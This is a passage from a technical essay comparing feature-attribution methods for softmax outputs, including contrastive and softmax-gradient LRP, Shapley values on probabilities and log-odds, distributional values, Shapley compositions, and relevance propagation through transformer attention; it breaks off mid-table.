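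Without biases, gradient times input sums to the weighted average of the leads, 0.731 × 1 + 0.269 × 2 = 1.269. The log-odds are lower than this average by $H(\alpha)$, the entropy of the rivals' weights. This entropy is almost zero when one rival has nearly all the remaining probability, and about 6.9 when 999 rivals share it equally. A class that leads every rival by the same fixed amount becomes less probable as the number of rivals grows, and no input feature is responsible for that part of the log-odds.

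Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, derive a rule that conserves relevance in the pooling layer. They developed it for models that assign data points to clusters, but the formula for the log-odds is the same. Each rival's neuron receives $\alpha_k$ times the relevance of the output. To find a root point, they lower all the leads by the same amount until the soft minimum reaches zero. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the function is linear along that path and the Taylor expansion has no remainder. In the toy classifier, the neuron for rival B receives 0.502 and the neuron for rival C receives 0.185, for a total of 0.687.

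The next layer has to divide these amounts among the features, and there are two ways to do it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, which uses the same pooling rule to explain why a model considers an input unusual, splits each neuron's relevance into a part proportional to the neuron's value and a remainder. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) then treats the remainder as zero, which is accurate when one neuron dominates the soft minimum. Kauffmann and colleagues keep the remainder and add it to the neuron's bias. With the basic rule in the linear layer, the results for the toy classifier are:

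| Treatment of the remainder | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.594 | 0 | 0.092 | 0 | 0.687 |
| Add it to the bias | 1 | 0 | 0.269 | −0.582 | 0.687 |

Ignoring the remainder makes the features' relevances add up exactly to the log-odds, but it can also reverse their signs. Suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first class's logit is 0.288 higher than each rival's, but its log-odds are −0.405. Dividing the full −0.405 among the features gives negative relevance to the features that put the class ahead. If the remainder of −0.693 goes to the bias instead, these features keep a total relevance of +0.288. That seems better, even though the heatmap alone no longer adds up to the log-odds.

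Since each rival has its own neuron, one can also look at the relevance that passes through a single rival. Kauffmann and colleagues did this for handwritten digits, using models with one cluster per digit. For an image of a 0, the relevance through rival "1" formed a vertical bar, while the relevance through rival "3" highlighted a stroke at the top. For an image of a 3, the relevance through "5", an important rival, was on the top part of the digit.

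They also tested the complete heatmaps by pixel-flipping. Their method did better than squared slopes and gradient times input, but worse than two slower methods, one a form of Integrated Gradients. The slower methods used the same reference image as the test, which gave them an advantage.

### Subtracting relevance at the output

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, took a different approach after the $z^+$ rule gave them nearly identical heatmaps for "zebra" and "African elephant" in pictures of both animals. Their method, contrastive LRP, computes a heatmap for the target class and another for an imaginary opposite, such as "not a zebra". It subtracts the opposite's heatmap and sets any negative results to zero. They tried two versions of the opposite:

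- All the other classes together, with the target's logit divided equally among them.
- The target class with its last-layer weights multiplied by −1.

The version with negated weights uses no information about the other classes. Under the $z^+$ rule, it assigns the opposing relevance to the hidden neurons that lower the target's own logit. Both versions start from the value of the target's logit, so a negative logit would reverse the sign of the difference.

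Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, object to penalizing every other class equally. Their method starts instead from the slope of the target's probability with respect to each logit, so likelier rivals receive larger penalties. These are the starting relevances for class A of the toy classifier:

| Method | Output A | Output B | Output C | Sum |
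|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP on the logit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Contrastive LRP, all other classes | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Softmax-gradient LRP | 0.223 | −0.163 | −0.060 | 0 |

The difference is much larger with a thousand classes. If a network gives "zebra" a probability of 0.6 and "elephant" 0.39, contrastive LRP assigns the elephant about 0.1% of the total penalty, while softmax-gradient LRP assigns it 97.5%. Contrastive LRP still separated the two animals in Gu and colleagues' pictures, probably because $z^+$ heatmaps look so similar for all classes that even the average heatmap of the other 999 marks the elephant.

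In both methods the starting relevances add up to zero. With conserving rules, the heatmap's values also add up to zero until the last step removes the negative ones. These values aren't shares of any output, whether the logit, the probability or the log-odds, but they can show where the evidence for the target outweighs the evidence for the competing classes.

Wang and Wang also consider the softmax gradient insufficiently justified as a starting relevance. The toy classifier suggests why. In LRP, a neuron's relevance is usually its value times a factor that works like a slope, but Iwana and colleagues' method starts from the slope alone. If the three features are the last hidden layer, the $z^+$ rule divides class A's 0.223 equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. It assigns the penalties for B and C entirely to $x_2$, the only feature that raises their logits. The result is (0.111, −0.111, 0),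 although $x_3$ affects the probabilities and $x_2$ does not. Setting negative values to zero hides the mistake for $x_2$, but $x_3$ still receives nothing. After rescaling, contrastive LRP with all the other classes gives the same result.

### Tests of the contrastive LRP methods

Gu and colleagues tested how well the heatmaps located objects in the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They used different thresholds to keep only the strongest part of each heatmap, then checked whether it lay inside the box annotators drew around the object. Both versions of contrastive LRP did consistently better than ordinary LRP. On VGG16, Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that blocks negative signals during the backward pass, did better still at some thresholds.

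They also replaced a 9 × 9 patch around the most relevant pixel with average pixel values and measured how far the activation for the correct class fell:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Ordinary LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, all other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, negated weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

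On VGG16, contrastive LRP was only slightly better than ordinary LRP. Guided Backpropagation performed clearly best, although Gu and colleagues point out that its heatmaps do not depend on the class. The test, like pixel-flipping, seems to measure mostly whether a method finds the main object.

Iwana and colleagues repeated the patch test, which removes the patch an explanation marks as most relevant, for the class with the second-highest probability. This class often belongs to another object in the picture. Removing the patch chosen by Softmax-gradient LRP lowered the probability of that class the most at every patch size from 1 to 9 pixels. Contrastive LRP came next, ahead of Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation. With ordinary LRP, removing the patch made the class more likely, presumably because the patch lay on the main object.

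This is the best evidence that subtracting the likely competing classes helps. The advantage was smaller for the correct class. Softmax-gradient LRP still beat the other LRP methods, but Guided Grad-CAM was slightly better for patches of 5 pixels or more. Guided Grad-CAM also located objects better unless the test included at least 67% of the positive pixels in the heatmap.

Softmax-gradient LRP did poorly when the object filled the whole picture or only a minor part of it, such as chocolate sauce. Iwana and colleagues think the penalties from other classes overwhelmed the target in these cases. Contrastive LRP had the same problem. Gu and colleagues found that its heatmaps for similar classes remained similar.

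### Subtracting whole heatmaps

Wang and Wang's method applies the subtraction to complete heatmaps, so it works with many attribution methods. If $\phi^c$ is the heatmap for the logit of class $c$, the contrastive heatmap is

$$\phi^c - \sum_{k\neq c} \alpha_k\, \phi^k$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ are the same as the weights on the rival classes in the log-odds. For gradients, this is the gradient of the log-odds, which has the same pattern as the gradient of the probability. Wang and Wang prove the corresponding result for gradient times input and, like Cai, for Grad-CAM without its final ReLU. Running the existing software on the probability gives the same pattern, so a user doesn't need to compute a heatmap for every class.

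They compare their weights with two simpler choices. Mean contrast subtracts the average heatmap of all the other classes, and max contrast subtracts only that of the strongest rival. With gradient times input, all three remove $x_2$ from the toy classifier's heatmap, but they disagree about $x_3$:

| Contrast for class A | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Max | 1 | 0 | 0 |
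| Weighted | 1 | 0 | 0.269 |

Max contrast ignores class C, while mean contrast weights B and C equally. Weighted contrast depends on the network's probabilities.

Explaining the probability as a shortcut doesn't work for Integrated Gradients, because the weights of the competing classes change along the path. In the toy classifier, this shortcut would give $x_3$ about 38% as much attribution as $x_1$, instead of 27%.

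Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments with their own code. In one experiment, they used nine ImageNet networks and changed each pixel slightly in the direction a heatmap indicated. Weighted and max contrast raised the target class's probability and the accuracy, while ordinary gradients and mean contrast raised the logit. Each heatmap thus changed the kind of output it was meant to explain. Mean contrast behaved like the ordinary gradient because, with so many classes, each competing class's heatmap has a tiny weight.

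In another experiment, they used a VGG-16 trained on 200 bird species and selected photographs where the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the pixels with positive or negative relevance for one species and blurred the rest, keeping the same number of pixels for both methods. The table gives the Grad-CAM results as that species' share of the top two species' combined probability.

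| Pixels kept | Likeliest species, ordinary | Likeliest species, contrastive | Second species, ordinary | Second species, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.712 | 0.712 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Positive | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Negative | 0.428 | 0.271 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

For the second species, ordinary Grad-CAM hardly distinguished evidence for the class from evidence against it. Keeping the negative pixels even raised that species' share from 0.288 to 0.402, perhaps because any heavy blurring makes the network less sure which bird it is. The contrastive heatmap could reverse the prediction. However, the test favors the contrastive heatmap, because it measures how two classes divide their probability, which is almost exactly what that heatmap explains.

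In their reproduction, Eriksson and colleagues also found that the original paper contained an incorrect equation and that its experiments had used pixel changes three times as large as reported. They got similar numbers, but their heatmaps looked different, with much larger negative areas. When they adapted FullGrad, another gradient method, every value in the contrastive heatmap was negative, so they had to rescale the heatmaps before comparing areas for and against a class.

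*DiffCAM Data Driven Saliency Maps by Capturing Feature Differences* (2025) builds a heatmap by comparing an image's features with those of a group of real images that the user chooses. The group can come from all the other classes, one rival class, or the image's own class. This lets the user ask more specific questions, but the features that distinguish the image from the group may not be the ones that determine the classifier's decision. For vision transformers, *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) uses gradients to make attention-based heatmaps more specific to the predicted class. It worked particularly well on larger models, though the tests covered only networks pretrained on ImageNet.

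### Is this still an explanation of the class?

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?". One can object that all these methods address the second question, and a heatmap made for one question can be misleading when used for the other. When all the likely classes are dogs, the features they share mostly cancel out, so a contrastive heatmap for "beagle" wouldn't show why the network detects a dog in the picture.

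A similar problem arises with the train photograph. Passenger cars often appear behind locomotives, so the network may have learned to treat a locomotive as evidence of a passenger car. The logit heatmap would show this, but the log-odds heatmap hides it because the locomotive supports the locomotive class even more. Someone checking whether the network relies on context would want to see both heatmaps.

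A contrastive heatmap also depends on the list of classes. If the network had no class for locomotives but was otherwise the same, the locomotive might count in favor of "passenger car" even in the log-odds. The softmax makes these two classes compete, although a train usually has both a locomotive and passenger cars.

Wang and Wang reply that people who ask why an image belongs to a class usually want to know why it belongs to that class rather than another, and they cite work in philosophy and psychology in support. *Counterfactual based Saliency Map Towards Visual Contrastive Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023) provides some evidence that users like contrastive explanations. In its user study, these explanations raised users' confidence significantly compared with standard heatmaps. But users can be more confident without understanding the network better.

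Shift invariance supports a stronger reply. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that the gradient of a single logit is arbitrary, so the predictions alone don't determine what counts as evidence for a class. Only the contrastive question of what favors that class over its rivals has the same answer for every network with the same probabilities.

When a user has a particular rival in mind, the simplest function to explain is the difference between the two logits. Adding the same constant to both logits doesn't change it, and it needs no soft minimum, so no entropy is left over. In the toy classifier, gradient times input gives (1, 0, 0) for A against B and (1, 0, 1) for A against C, which sum exactly to A's leads of 1 and 2. Comparing the two explanations, we can see that $x_3$ matters only against C, which we can't tell from its single value of 0.269 in the log-odds heatmap.

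## What if the output is not a single real number?

Every method described so far divides one number among the features, even when that number compares one class with others. But a softmax classifier outputs a list of probabilities. Two proposals from 2024 attribute changes in the whole list to the features. Both build on the Shapley value, which in its usual form also requires a single-number output.

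### How SHAP turns a classifier into a game

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies Shapley values to a model by treating its input features as players who can form coalitions. The payoff $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in coalition $S$ are present. The absent features take baseline values, or SHAP averages over the values they have in the data. With $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

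$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

A feature's Shapley value is its average effect when one adds the features one by one in random order. The values add up to the model's output minus the baseline payoff $v(\emptyset)$, so the function can be negative and needs no root point. The method therefore works for a class probability that never reaches zero, but the payoff must be a real number.

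Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* that users usually get a single real number by picking the probability of one class. Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) still assume a real-valued model in *SHAPSHIFT*, where they use Shapley values to explain why a model's average prediction changes from one dataset to another. They add a "scalarisation" step for any other kind of model.

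The table shows the payoffs for class A of the toy classifier, with absent features set to zero.

| Features present | Probability | Log-odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | −0.693 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 0.576 | 0.307 | 1 |
| $x_3$ | 0.422 | −0.313 | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 0.665 | 0.687 | 1 |

Adding $x_2$ to any of these coalitions raises the logit by 1 and leaves the other two payoffs unchanged. The Shapley values are:

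| Payoff | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.243 | 0 | 0.089 |
| Log-odds | 1 | 0 | 0.380 |
| Logit | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As with gradients, the logit gives a different pattern. The probability and the log-odds nearly agree here, since $x_3$ gets 37% as much as $x_1$ on one scale and 38% on the other.

### When two features change places

With only two features and a fixed baseline, Shapley values rank the features in the same order whether they are computed for the probability or the log-odds. The difference between the two Shapley values is $v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})$, and whichever coalition has the higher probability also has the higher log-odds. The order can reverse when SHAP averages over the data instead of using a fixed baseline.

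Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derive formulas for this case. They study logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed features, and replace the logistic curve with a close approximation. Suppose a bank's model gives a loan application log-odds of $u + w$, and the bank approves it if they are above zero. Both features average zero, but $u$ has a standard deviation of 2 and $w$ of 1. For an applicant with $u = 1$ and $w = 1.2$, the formulas give:

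| Payoff | $u$ | $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1 | 1.2 |
| Probability | 0.219 | 0.197 |
| Decision (1 = approve, 0 = reject) | 0.308 | 0.192 |

On the log-odds, an unknown feature contributes its average, so its spread doesn't matter, but it does matter on the probability and the decision. Someone who knows only that $u = 1$ can be fairly confident of approval, because $w$ rarely falls below −1. Knowing only that $w = 1.2$ justifies less confidence, because $u$ varies more. For this applicant, $w$ would have to exceed 1.36 to rank first on the probability, and 2 to rank first on the decision.

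Kumar and Chandran simulated a million inputs with these spreads. Explanations of the log-odds and the probability differed on the most important feature in 3.5% of cases and on a sign in 6.5%. When the average log-odds were 1 instead of 0, these rates rose to 5.5% and 10.7%. The differences nearly disappeared when both spreads were small, because the probability is then almost a straight-line function of the log-odds. They recommend explaining whichever output the user acts on, such as the decision for loan approvals and the probability for estimates of the default rate.

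The log-odds are easier to divide among the features when the model already adds them up feature by feature, as a two-class naive Bayes classifier does. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) proves that, for a suitable reference distribution, the classifier's Shapley values differ from the terms of that sum only by a shift that is the same for every input.

### Measuring distances between distributions

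An explanation can use the whole list of probabilities by measuring how far each feature moves it. One such measure, relative entropy (also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence), is never negative, so it can't distinguish a feature that moves the list towards the final prediction from one that moves it away. Utkin, Konstantinov and Vishniakov (2021), in *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions*, add that the resulting values lose some of the properties of Shapley values.

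One approach measures how much closer each feature brings the list of class scores to the final prediction. These values can be negative, and they add up to the distance between the baseline and the prediction. But each value is a single number, so it doesn't show which classes' scores rose or fell.

### The probability of switching class

Franceschi and colleagues treat the model's output as a random draw from its class probabilities and measure how often adding a feature changes the drawn class. They call this measure a **distributional value**.

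With two classes, suppose that adding a feature raises the probability of "yes" from 0.3 to 0.8. Draw a random number between 0 and 1, and predict "yes" if it is below the probability. If one uses the same random number before and after adding the feature, the prediction switches from "no" to "yes" when the number lies between 0.3 and 0.8, which happens half the time. It never switches the other way. Write $\pi_S$ for the probability of "yes" with coalition $S$. Averaging over coalitions with the Shapley weights gives two numbers per feature:

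$$q_i^+ = \mathbb{E}_S\bigl[\max(0,\ \pi_{S\cup i} - \pi_S)\bigr], \qquad q_i^- = \mathbb{E}_S\bigl[\max(0,\ \pi_S - \pi_{S\cup i})\bigr]$$

The ordinary Shapley value is $q_i^+ - q_i^-$. The sum $q_i^+ + q_i^-$ is the probability of a switch in either direction, which serves as a measure of importance.

A feature's Shapley value and its importance can differ completely. Suppose a model predicts "yes" when exactly one of two features is present. Adding a feature to an empty coalition switches the output to "yes", and adding it when the other feature is already present switches the output to "no". These switches cancel out, so both features have a Shapley value of 0. Their distributional values are $q^+ = q^- = 1/2$, so their importance is 1.

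Something similar happened with a random forest that predicted people's incomes from census data. For one misclassified person, race had a Shapley value close to zero, but its distributional value had a clearly nonzero variance, so race was switching predictions in both directions. Among people with high incomes, the model correctly identified 46.1% of Black people and 60.7% of white people. Changing only the race feature moved these figures to 53.8% and 57.3%.

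The random number must be shared because, with separate draws, a feature with no effect would still appear to switch the output with probability $2\pi(1-\pi)$, which is one half at $\pi = 0.5$.

With three or more classes, Franceschi and colleagues add independent Gumbel noise to each logit and pick the class with the largest sum, which reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. They use the same noise with and without the feature, and derive a formula for the probability of each switch from one class to another, so they don't need to sample the noise. In the toy classifier, $x_1$ raises only the logit of A, so it can only cause switches to A. Feature $x_3$ lowers only the logit of C, so it can only cause switches away from C.

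| Feature | B to A | C to A | C to B | Any switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0 | 0.243 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0.089 | 0.061 | 0.150 |

The SHAP values for the probability of A are the totals of the switches to A, since no feature causes a switch away from it. The table also shows that $x_1$ shifts probability to A from both other classes, while $x_3$ shifts it only from C.

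Franceschi and colleagues state that these values don't depend on how one turns random noise into a class, provided the class probabilities are exact. The toy classifier is a counterexample. Adding $x_1$ to a blank input changes the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.576, 0.212, 0.212). With Gumbel noise, 0.121 switches from B to A and 0.121 from C to A. One could instead draw a single number between 0 and 1 and divide that interval into segments for A, B and C, in that order. The class probabilities would be the same, but 0.243 would switch from B to A and 0.121 from C to B. The Gumbel method seems more sensible, because a feature that helps only A then moves probability only to A, but the switching probabilities still depend on which method one chooses.

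A switch in this sense can also occur without changing the predicted class. For example, raising the probability of the most likely class from 0.55 to 0.95 counts as a switch with probability 0.4.

### Distributional values in practice

On the Iris dataset, where the task is to predict a flower's species from four measurements, Franceschi and colleagues ranked the features by their probability of causing any switch. They compared this ranking with one from a common shortcut, which sums each feature's absolute SHAP values over the classes. The two rankings differed for about 80% of the training examples, and in about a third of those they had different top features.

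For a photograph that ResNet-50 classified as an Egyptian cat, the ears and tail mattered most for switches from "fox squirrel", and a paw for switches from "plastic bag". When the network mistook a desktop computer for a monitor, the base of the screen stood out. In a test on that picture and one handwritten 8, pixels were removed in the order of their switching probabilities. This moved probability from one class to a chosen rival, usually faster than removing pixels in the order of their SHAP values. Two images are too few to show how general the advantage is.

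They also treated the subject's gender as a player and measured how it changed the next word in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Over several rephrasings of "He works as a", changing the subject to "she" switched the word with probability 0.80. The most common switch was from "pilot" to "nurse", at 0.29. In the largest version of GPT-2, the overall probability of a switch was 0.46. These figures cover only a chosen list of about a hundred continuations.

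As with SHAP, the main difficulty is computation, because the number of coalitions doubles with each extra feature. For images, the researchers estimated the values from 1,000 random orders and set absent pixels to black. The output is also large, because 1,000 classes allow 999,000 different switches. For ImageNet, they therefore kept the 25 most likely classes and merged the rest into "other". They say the method is not yet suitable for the general public.

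### Adding and averaging probability vectors

Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, need no random draws. They treat the probabilities as relative quantities, in which only the ratios between classes matter. This approach comes from statistics for data such as the mineral content of rocks, where the parts always add up to 100%. The set of all such lists is a **simplex**. John Aitchison defined addition and scaling on it as follows:

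$$p \oplus q = \frac{(p_1q_1,\ \dots,\ p_Dq_D)}{\sum_k p_kq_k}, \qquad \alpha \odot p = \frac{(p_1^\alpha,\ \dots,\ p_D^\alpha)}{\sum_k p_k^\alpha}$$

Adding two lists means multiplying them class by class and rescaling the result to sum to one. Adding the uniform list to another leaves the other unchanged. Bayes' rule likewise multiplies prior probabilities by likelihoods and rescales. To average two lists, one adds them and scales by 1/2, which gives a rescaled geometric mean. The average of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) is therefore (0.75, 0.25) rather than the ordinary average, (0.7, 0.3), because the ratios of the first entry to the second are 9 and 1, and their geometric mean is 3.

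A **Shapley composition** is the Shapley formula with these operations in place of ordinary addition and averaging. Each feature receives a list of positive numbers that sum to one. For the toy classifier:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| $x_1$ | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| $x_2$ | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| $x_3$ | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 |
| All four added with $\oplus$ | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

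There is a simpler way to get the same result. The softmax turns sums of logits into products, so a feature's Shapley composition is the softmax of its ordinary Shapley values for all the logits. For $x_2$, these values are (1, 1, 1), a common shift that the softmax removes. The method therefore gives logit explanations without their main defect. It also requires nonzero probabilities, because a zero has no usable ratio to the others. Softmax probabilities never reach zero, which helps here but was a problem for deep Taylor decomposition.

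Explaining the log-odds of each class separately does not work as well. In the toy classifier, adding the values for $x_1$ to the baseline log-odds and converting back to probabilities gives 0.576, 0.196 and 0.212. These sum to 0.984 rather than 1, so they are not a probability distribution, which Noé and colleagues consider incoherent.

They also state that Shapley compositions are the only solution that satisfies linearity, symmetry and efficiency (the counterpart of conservation). Uniqueness also requires a fourth axiom, that a feature which never changes the output receives nothing, because dividing the change equally among all features satisfies the other three.

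### Lengths and angles

The geometry also gives each composition a direction and a length, and the length measures the strength of a feature's effect. Noé and colleagues explained an Iris flower that a support vector machine had classified as versicolor. The compositions had lengths of 1.27 for petal width, 1.02 for petal length, 0.36 for sepal width and 0.28 for sepal length. The compositions for the two petal measurements pointed in almost the same direction. Petal length had almost no effect on the weight of virginica relative to the other two species, so it mainly separated versicolor from setosa.

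With three classes, all this fits on a flat page, and with four it fits in a three-dimensional plot, but ten classes need nine dimensions. For ten handwritten digits, the researchers showed selected comparisons, such as 0 against 6, or bar charts of each composition. They had first reduced the images to a few summary features. Their estimation method assumes independent features and becomes slow when there are many. They describe their experiments as simple proofs of concept.

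The length depends only on ratios, a drawback that they don't discuss. Lowering a class's probability from one in a million to one in a billion counts as much as any other thousandfold change. In the toy classifier, $x_1$ and $x_3$ have equal lengths, although $x_1$ contributes far more to the predicted class. With a thousand classes, a feature could seem important only because it changes the relative probabilities of classes that nobody would consider.

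Shapley compositions also average over coalitions, so opposite effects can still cancel. In the model that outputs "yes" when exactly one feature is present, softened so that no probability is exactly 0 or 1, both features would receive the uniform list, but distributional values would show their effect. I'd use distributional values to find features whose effects change direction between coalitions, and compositions to see how a feature changes the relative probabilities of a few plausible classes.

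### Regression, where zero is just another value

A regression model predicts a single real number, such as a price or an age, but zero seldom means that something is absent or undecided. In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) argue that the user should choose a reference value $\tilde{y}$ and explain $f(x) - \tilde{y}$.

In their example, two people bid 1,100 and 900 at an auction, and the item sells for the higher price. Relative to a price of zero, the Shapley values are 650 and 450. If the seller won't accept less than 1,000, the Shapley values divide only the extra 100. They are then 100 and 0, because the second bid is below the minimum. Both explanations are in units of money, so their size has a clear meaning, unlike the size of a share of a logit.

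With LRP, subtracting 1,000 from the last bias isn't enough, because the bias would absorb the change, as it does when one shifts a logit. Letzgus and colleagues either retrain the network on the shifted output or rewrite its last layers to compute the same shifted function from smaller activations. They compared the results with Shapley values on five small datasets. Compared with rescaling the original relevances, rewriting the layers reduced the squared error by 22% and retraining reduced it by 17%.

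In a network that estimates age from photographs, the parts of a face that stood out depended on the reference value. For a 96-year-old, nearly every facial feature mattered when the reference was age 10, but mainly the area around the eyes mattered when it was age 80.

### Complex-valued networks

Some networks compute with complex numbers, which suit data such as radar signals and MRI scans. Complex numbers have no natural order, so "positive relevance" and "the largest value" need new definitions. The Shapley formula still works, because it only adds, subtracts and averages. *DeepCSHAP* (Eilers and Jiang, 2024) points out that one can also explain the real and imaginary parts of a complex output separately.

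Fast approximations of SHAP are difficult to extend to complex-valued networks. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, divides each input's contribution by the input's difference from its baseline and passes this ratio back through the layers. For small differences, the ratio should approach a slope, but in a complex-valued network it may depend on the direction of the change. For example, if a function returns the real part of a number, the ratio is 1 for a small real change and 0 for a small imaginary one. Eilers and Jiang therefore keep separate ratios for the real and imaginary parts, and prove a chain rule for combining them across layers.

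They tested this on a network that received two radar images of different kinds of land and had to name both. A good explanation for one label should put its relevance on the matching image. Their method did best, while most methods that used the absolute size of the gradient gave about half the relevance to the wrong image. They compared it only with their own adaptations of gradient methods, because they had no earlier method for complex-valued networks.

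## Do the assumptions hold in transformers and language models?

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, contain softmaxes in two places. The output softmax turns the logits of tens of thousands of tokens into probabilities for the next token. The attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, use softmaxes to set how much to copy from each token. An explanation of a logit can leave out the output softmax, as with an image classifier. But the attention softmaxes are part of the computation that produces the logit, so a decomposition has to pass relevance through or around them.

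### The constant term in attention

An attention head computes three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, the key and the value. To update one token, the head compares that token's query with the key of each available token $i$, which gives a score $z_i$. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights $a_i$, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values, $\sum_i a_i v_i$.

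Like a class probability, an attention weight has no root point. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, expand the softmax around the actual scores instead:

$$a_i = a_i\Bigl(z_i - \sum_k a_k z_k\Bigr) + b_i$$

The first term contains the contributions of the scores, and $b_i$ is a constant that belongs to none of them. With scores of (2, 1, 0), the first token's weight is 0.665. The scores account for 0.283 of this, or 42%, and the constant for the other 58%. Over all three tokens, the score terms sum to 0 and the constants sum to 1, because the weights add up to 1 whatever the scores are. Achtibat and colleagues compare the constant to a bias, since each weight is $1/N$ even when all $N$ scores are zero.

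A token affects an attention head's output both through its value and through the attention scores. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with gradient times input, this adds a term to the total relevance that depends on the covariance between the scores and the token representations. This term is rarely zero, because the head computes the scores from those same representations.

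Layer normalization causes a larger loss. It shifts and rescales each list of activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so doubling the input barely changes the output. The relevances from gradient times input therefore almost cancel. The fraction that survives is

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With the common value of $10^{-6}$ and a variance of 1, only a millionth of the relevance gets through. In a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the summed relevances were almost anticorrelated with the output they should have matched.

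### Two ways past the softmax

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants, so the head becomes a linear layer with weights $a_i$ and the basic rule applies. They also treat the standard deviation in layer normalization as a constant. In code, this means blocking the gradient at those two places and then computing gradient times input. The summed relevances matched the output closely, apart from small gaps that probably come from biases. However, queries and keys receive no relevance, so the heatmap shows what a head copied but not why it gave that token a large weight.

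AttnLRP handles layer normalization in the same way but gives the softmax its own rule:

1. It divides the relevance of each product $a_i v_i$ equally between the weight and the value.
2. It passes the weights' half back to the scores with $R(z_i) = z_i\bigl(R(a_i) - a_i \sum_k R(a_k)\bigr)$, and the constant terms absorb the remainder.
3. It divides each score's relevance equally between the query and the key.

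Suppose the three tokens with scores (2, 1, 0) have values of 1, 0 and 0. The head's output is 0.665, and the two methods divide it as follows. The last row shows the division after 10 is added to every score.

| Method | Value 1 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant weights | 0.665 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 0.333 | 0.223 | −0.081 | 0 | 0.191 |
| AttnLRP, scores (12, 11, 10) | 0.333 | 1.336 | −0.895 | −0.299 | 0.191 |

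AttnLRP shows that the second token lowered the output by competing for attention, which the other method can't show. But adding 10 to every score makes the relevances several times larger, even though the attention weights don't change. The difference goes to the bias in the keys if the shift comes from there, or to the tokens if it comes from something they all share, much as it went to feature $x_2$ in the toy classifier's logits.

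One could restore conservation by sharing the constant equally among the scores, as some earlier versions of LRP did. When Achtibat and colleagues tried this on a language model answering a question about Mount Everest, relevances that had been between −4 and 4 grew to around $10^{15}$, and the heatmap looked like random noise. A score of zero can receive part of the constant, and the rule for the layer below then divides that part by zero.

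### Which method works better?

Ali and colleagues tested the two parts of their method, fixing the attention weights and fixing the layer normalization, both separately and together. On film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, they started with a blank sentence and added the words back, most relevant first, while tracking the probability of the correct class. Plain gradient times input scored 0.847. Fixing only the attention weights gave 0.855, fixing only the normalization gave 0.907, and fixing both gave 0.908, so nearly all of the improvement came from the normalization. Attention mattered more in a second test, which removed the least relevant words and measured the squared change in the logits. The error was 2.10 for gradient times input, 1.78 with only the normalization fixed, and 1.56 with both fixed.

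Achtibat and colleagues compared the two softmax treatments by deleting the least relevant parts of the input first, then repeating the test with the most relevant parts first, and measuring the gap between the two curves. For question answering, they also checked whether the most relevant token was part of the correct answer.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations using grammar. A verb has to agree with its subject, so an explanation of why the model chose "are" over "is" should highlight the subject. The paper checked whether the subject was among the two most relevant tokens. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) removed one token at a time and correlated the change in the logit with the token's relevance. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and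 colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the explained logit the relevances add up to in vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches.

| Test (higher is better) | Model | Constant weights | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
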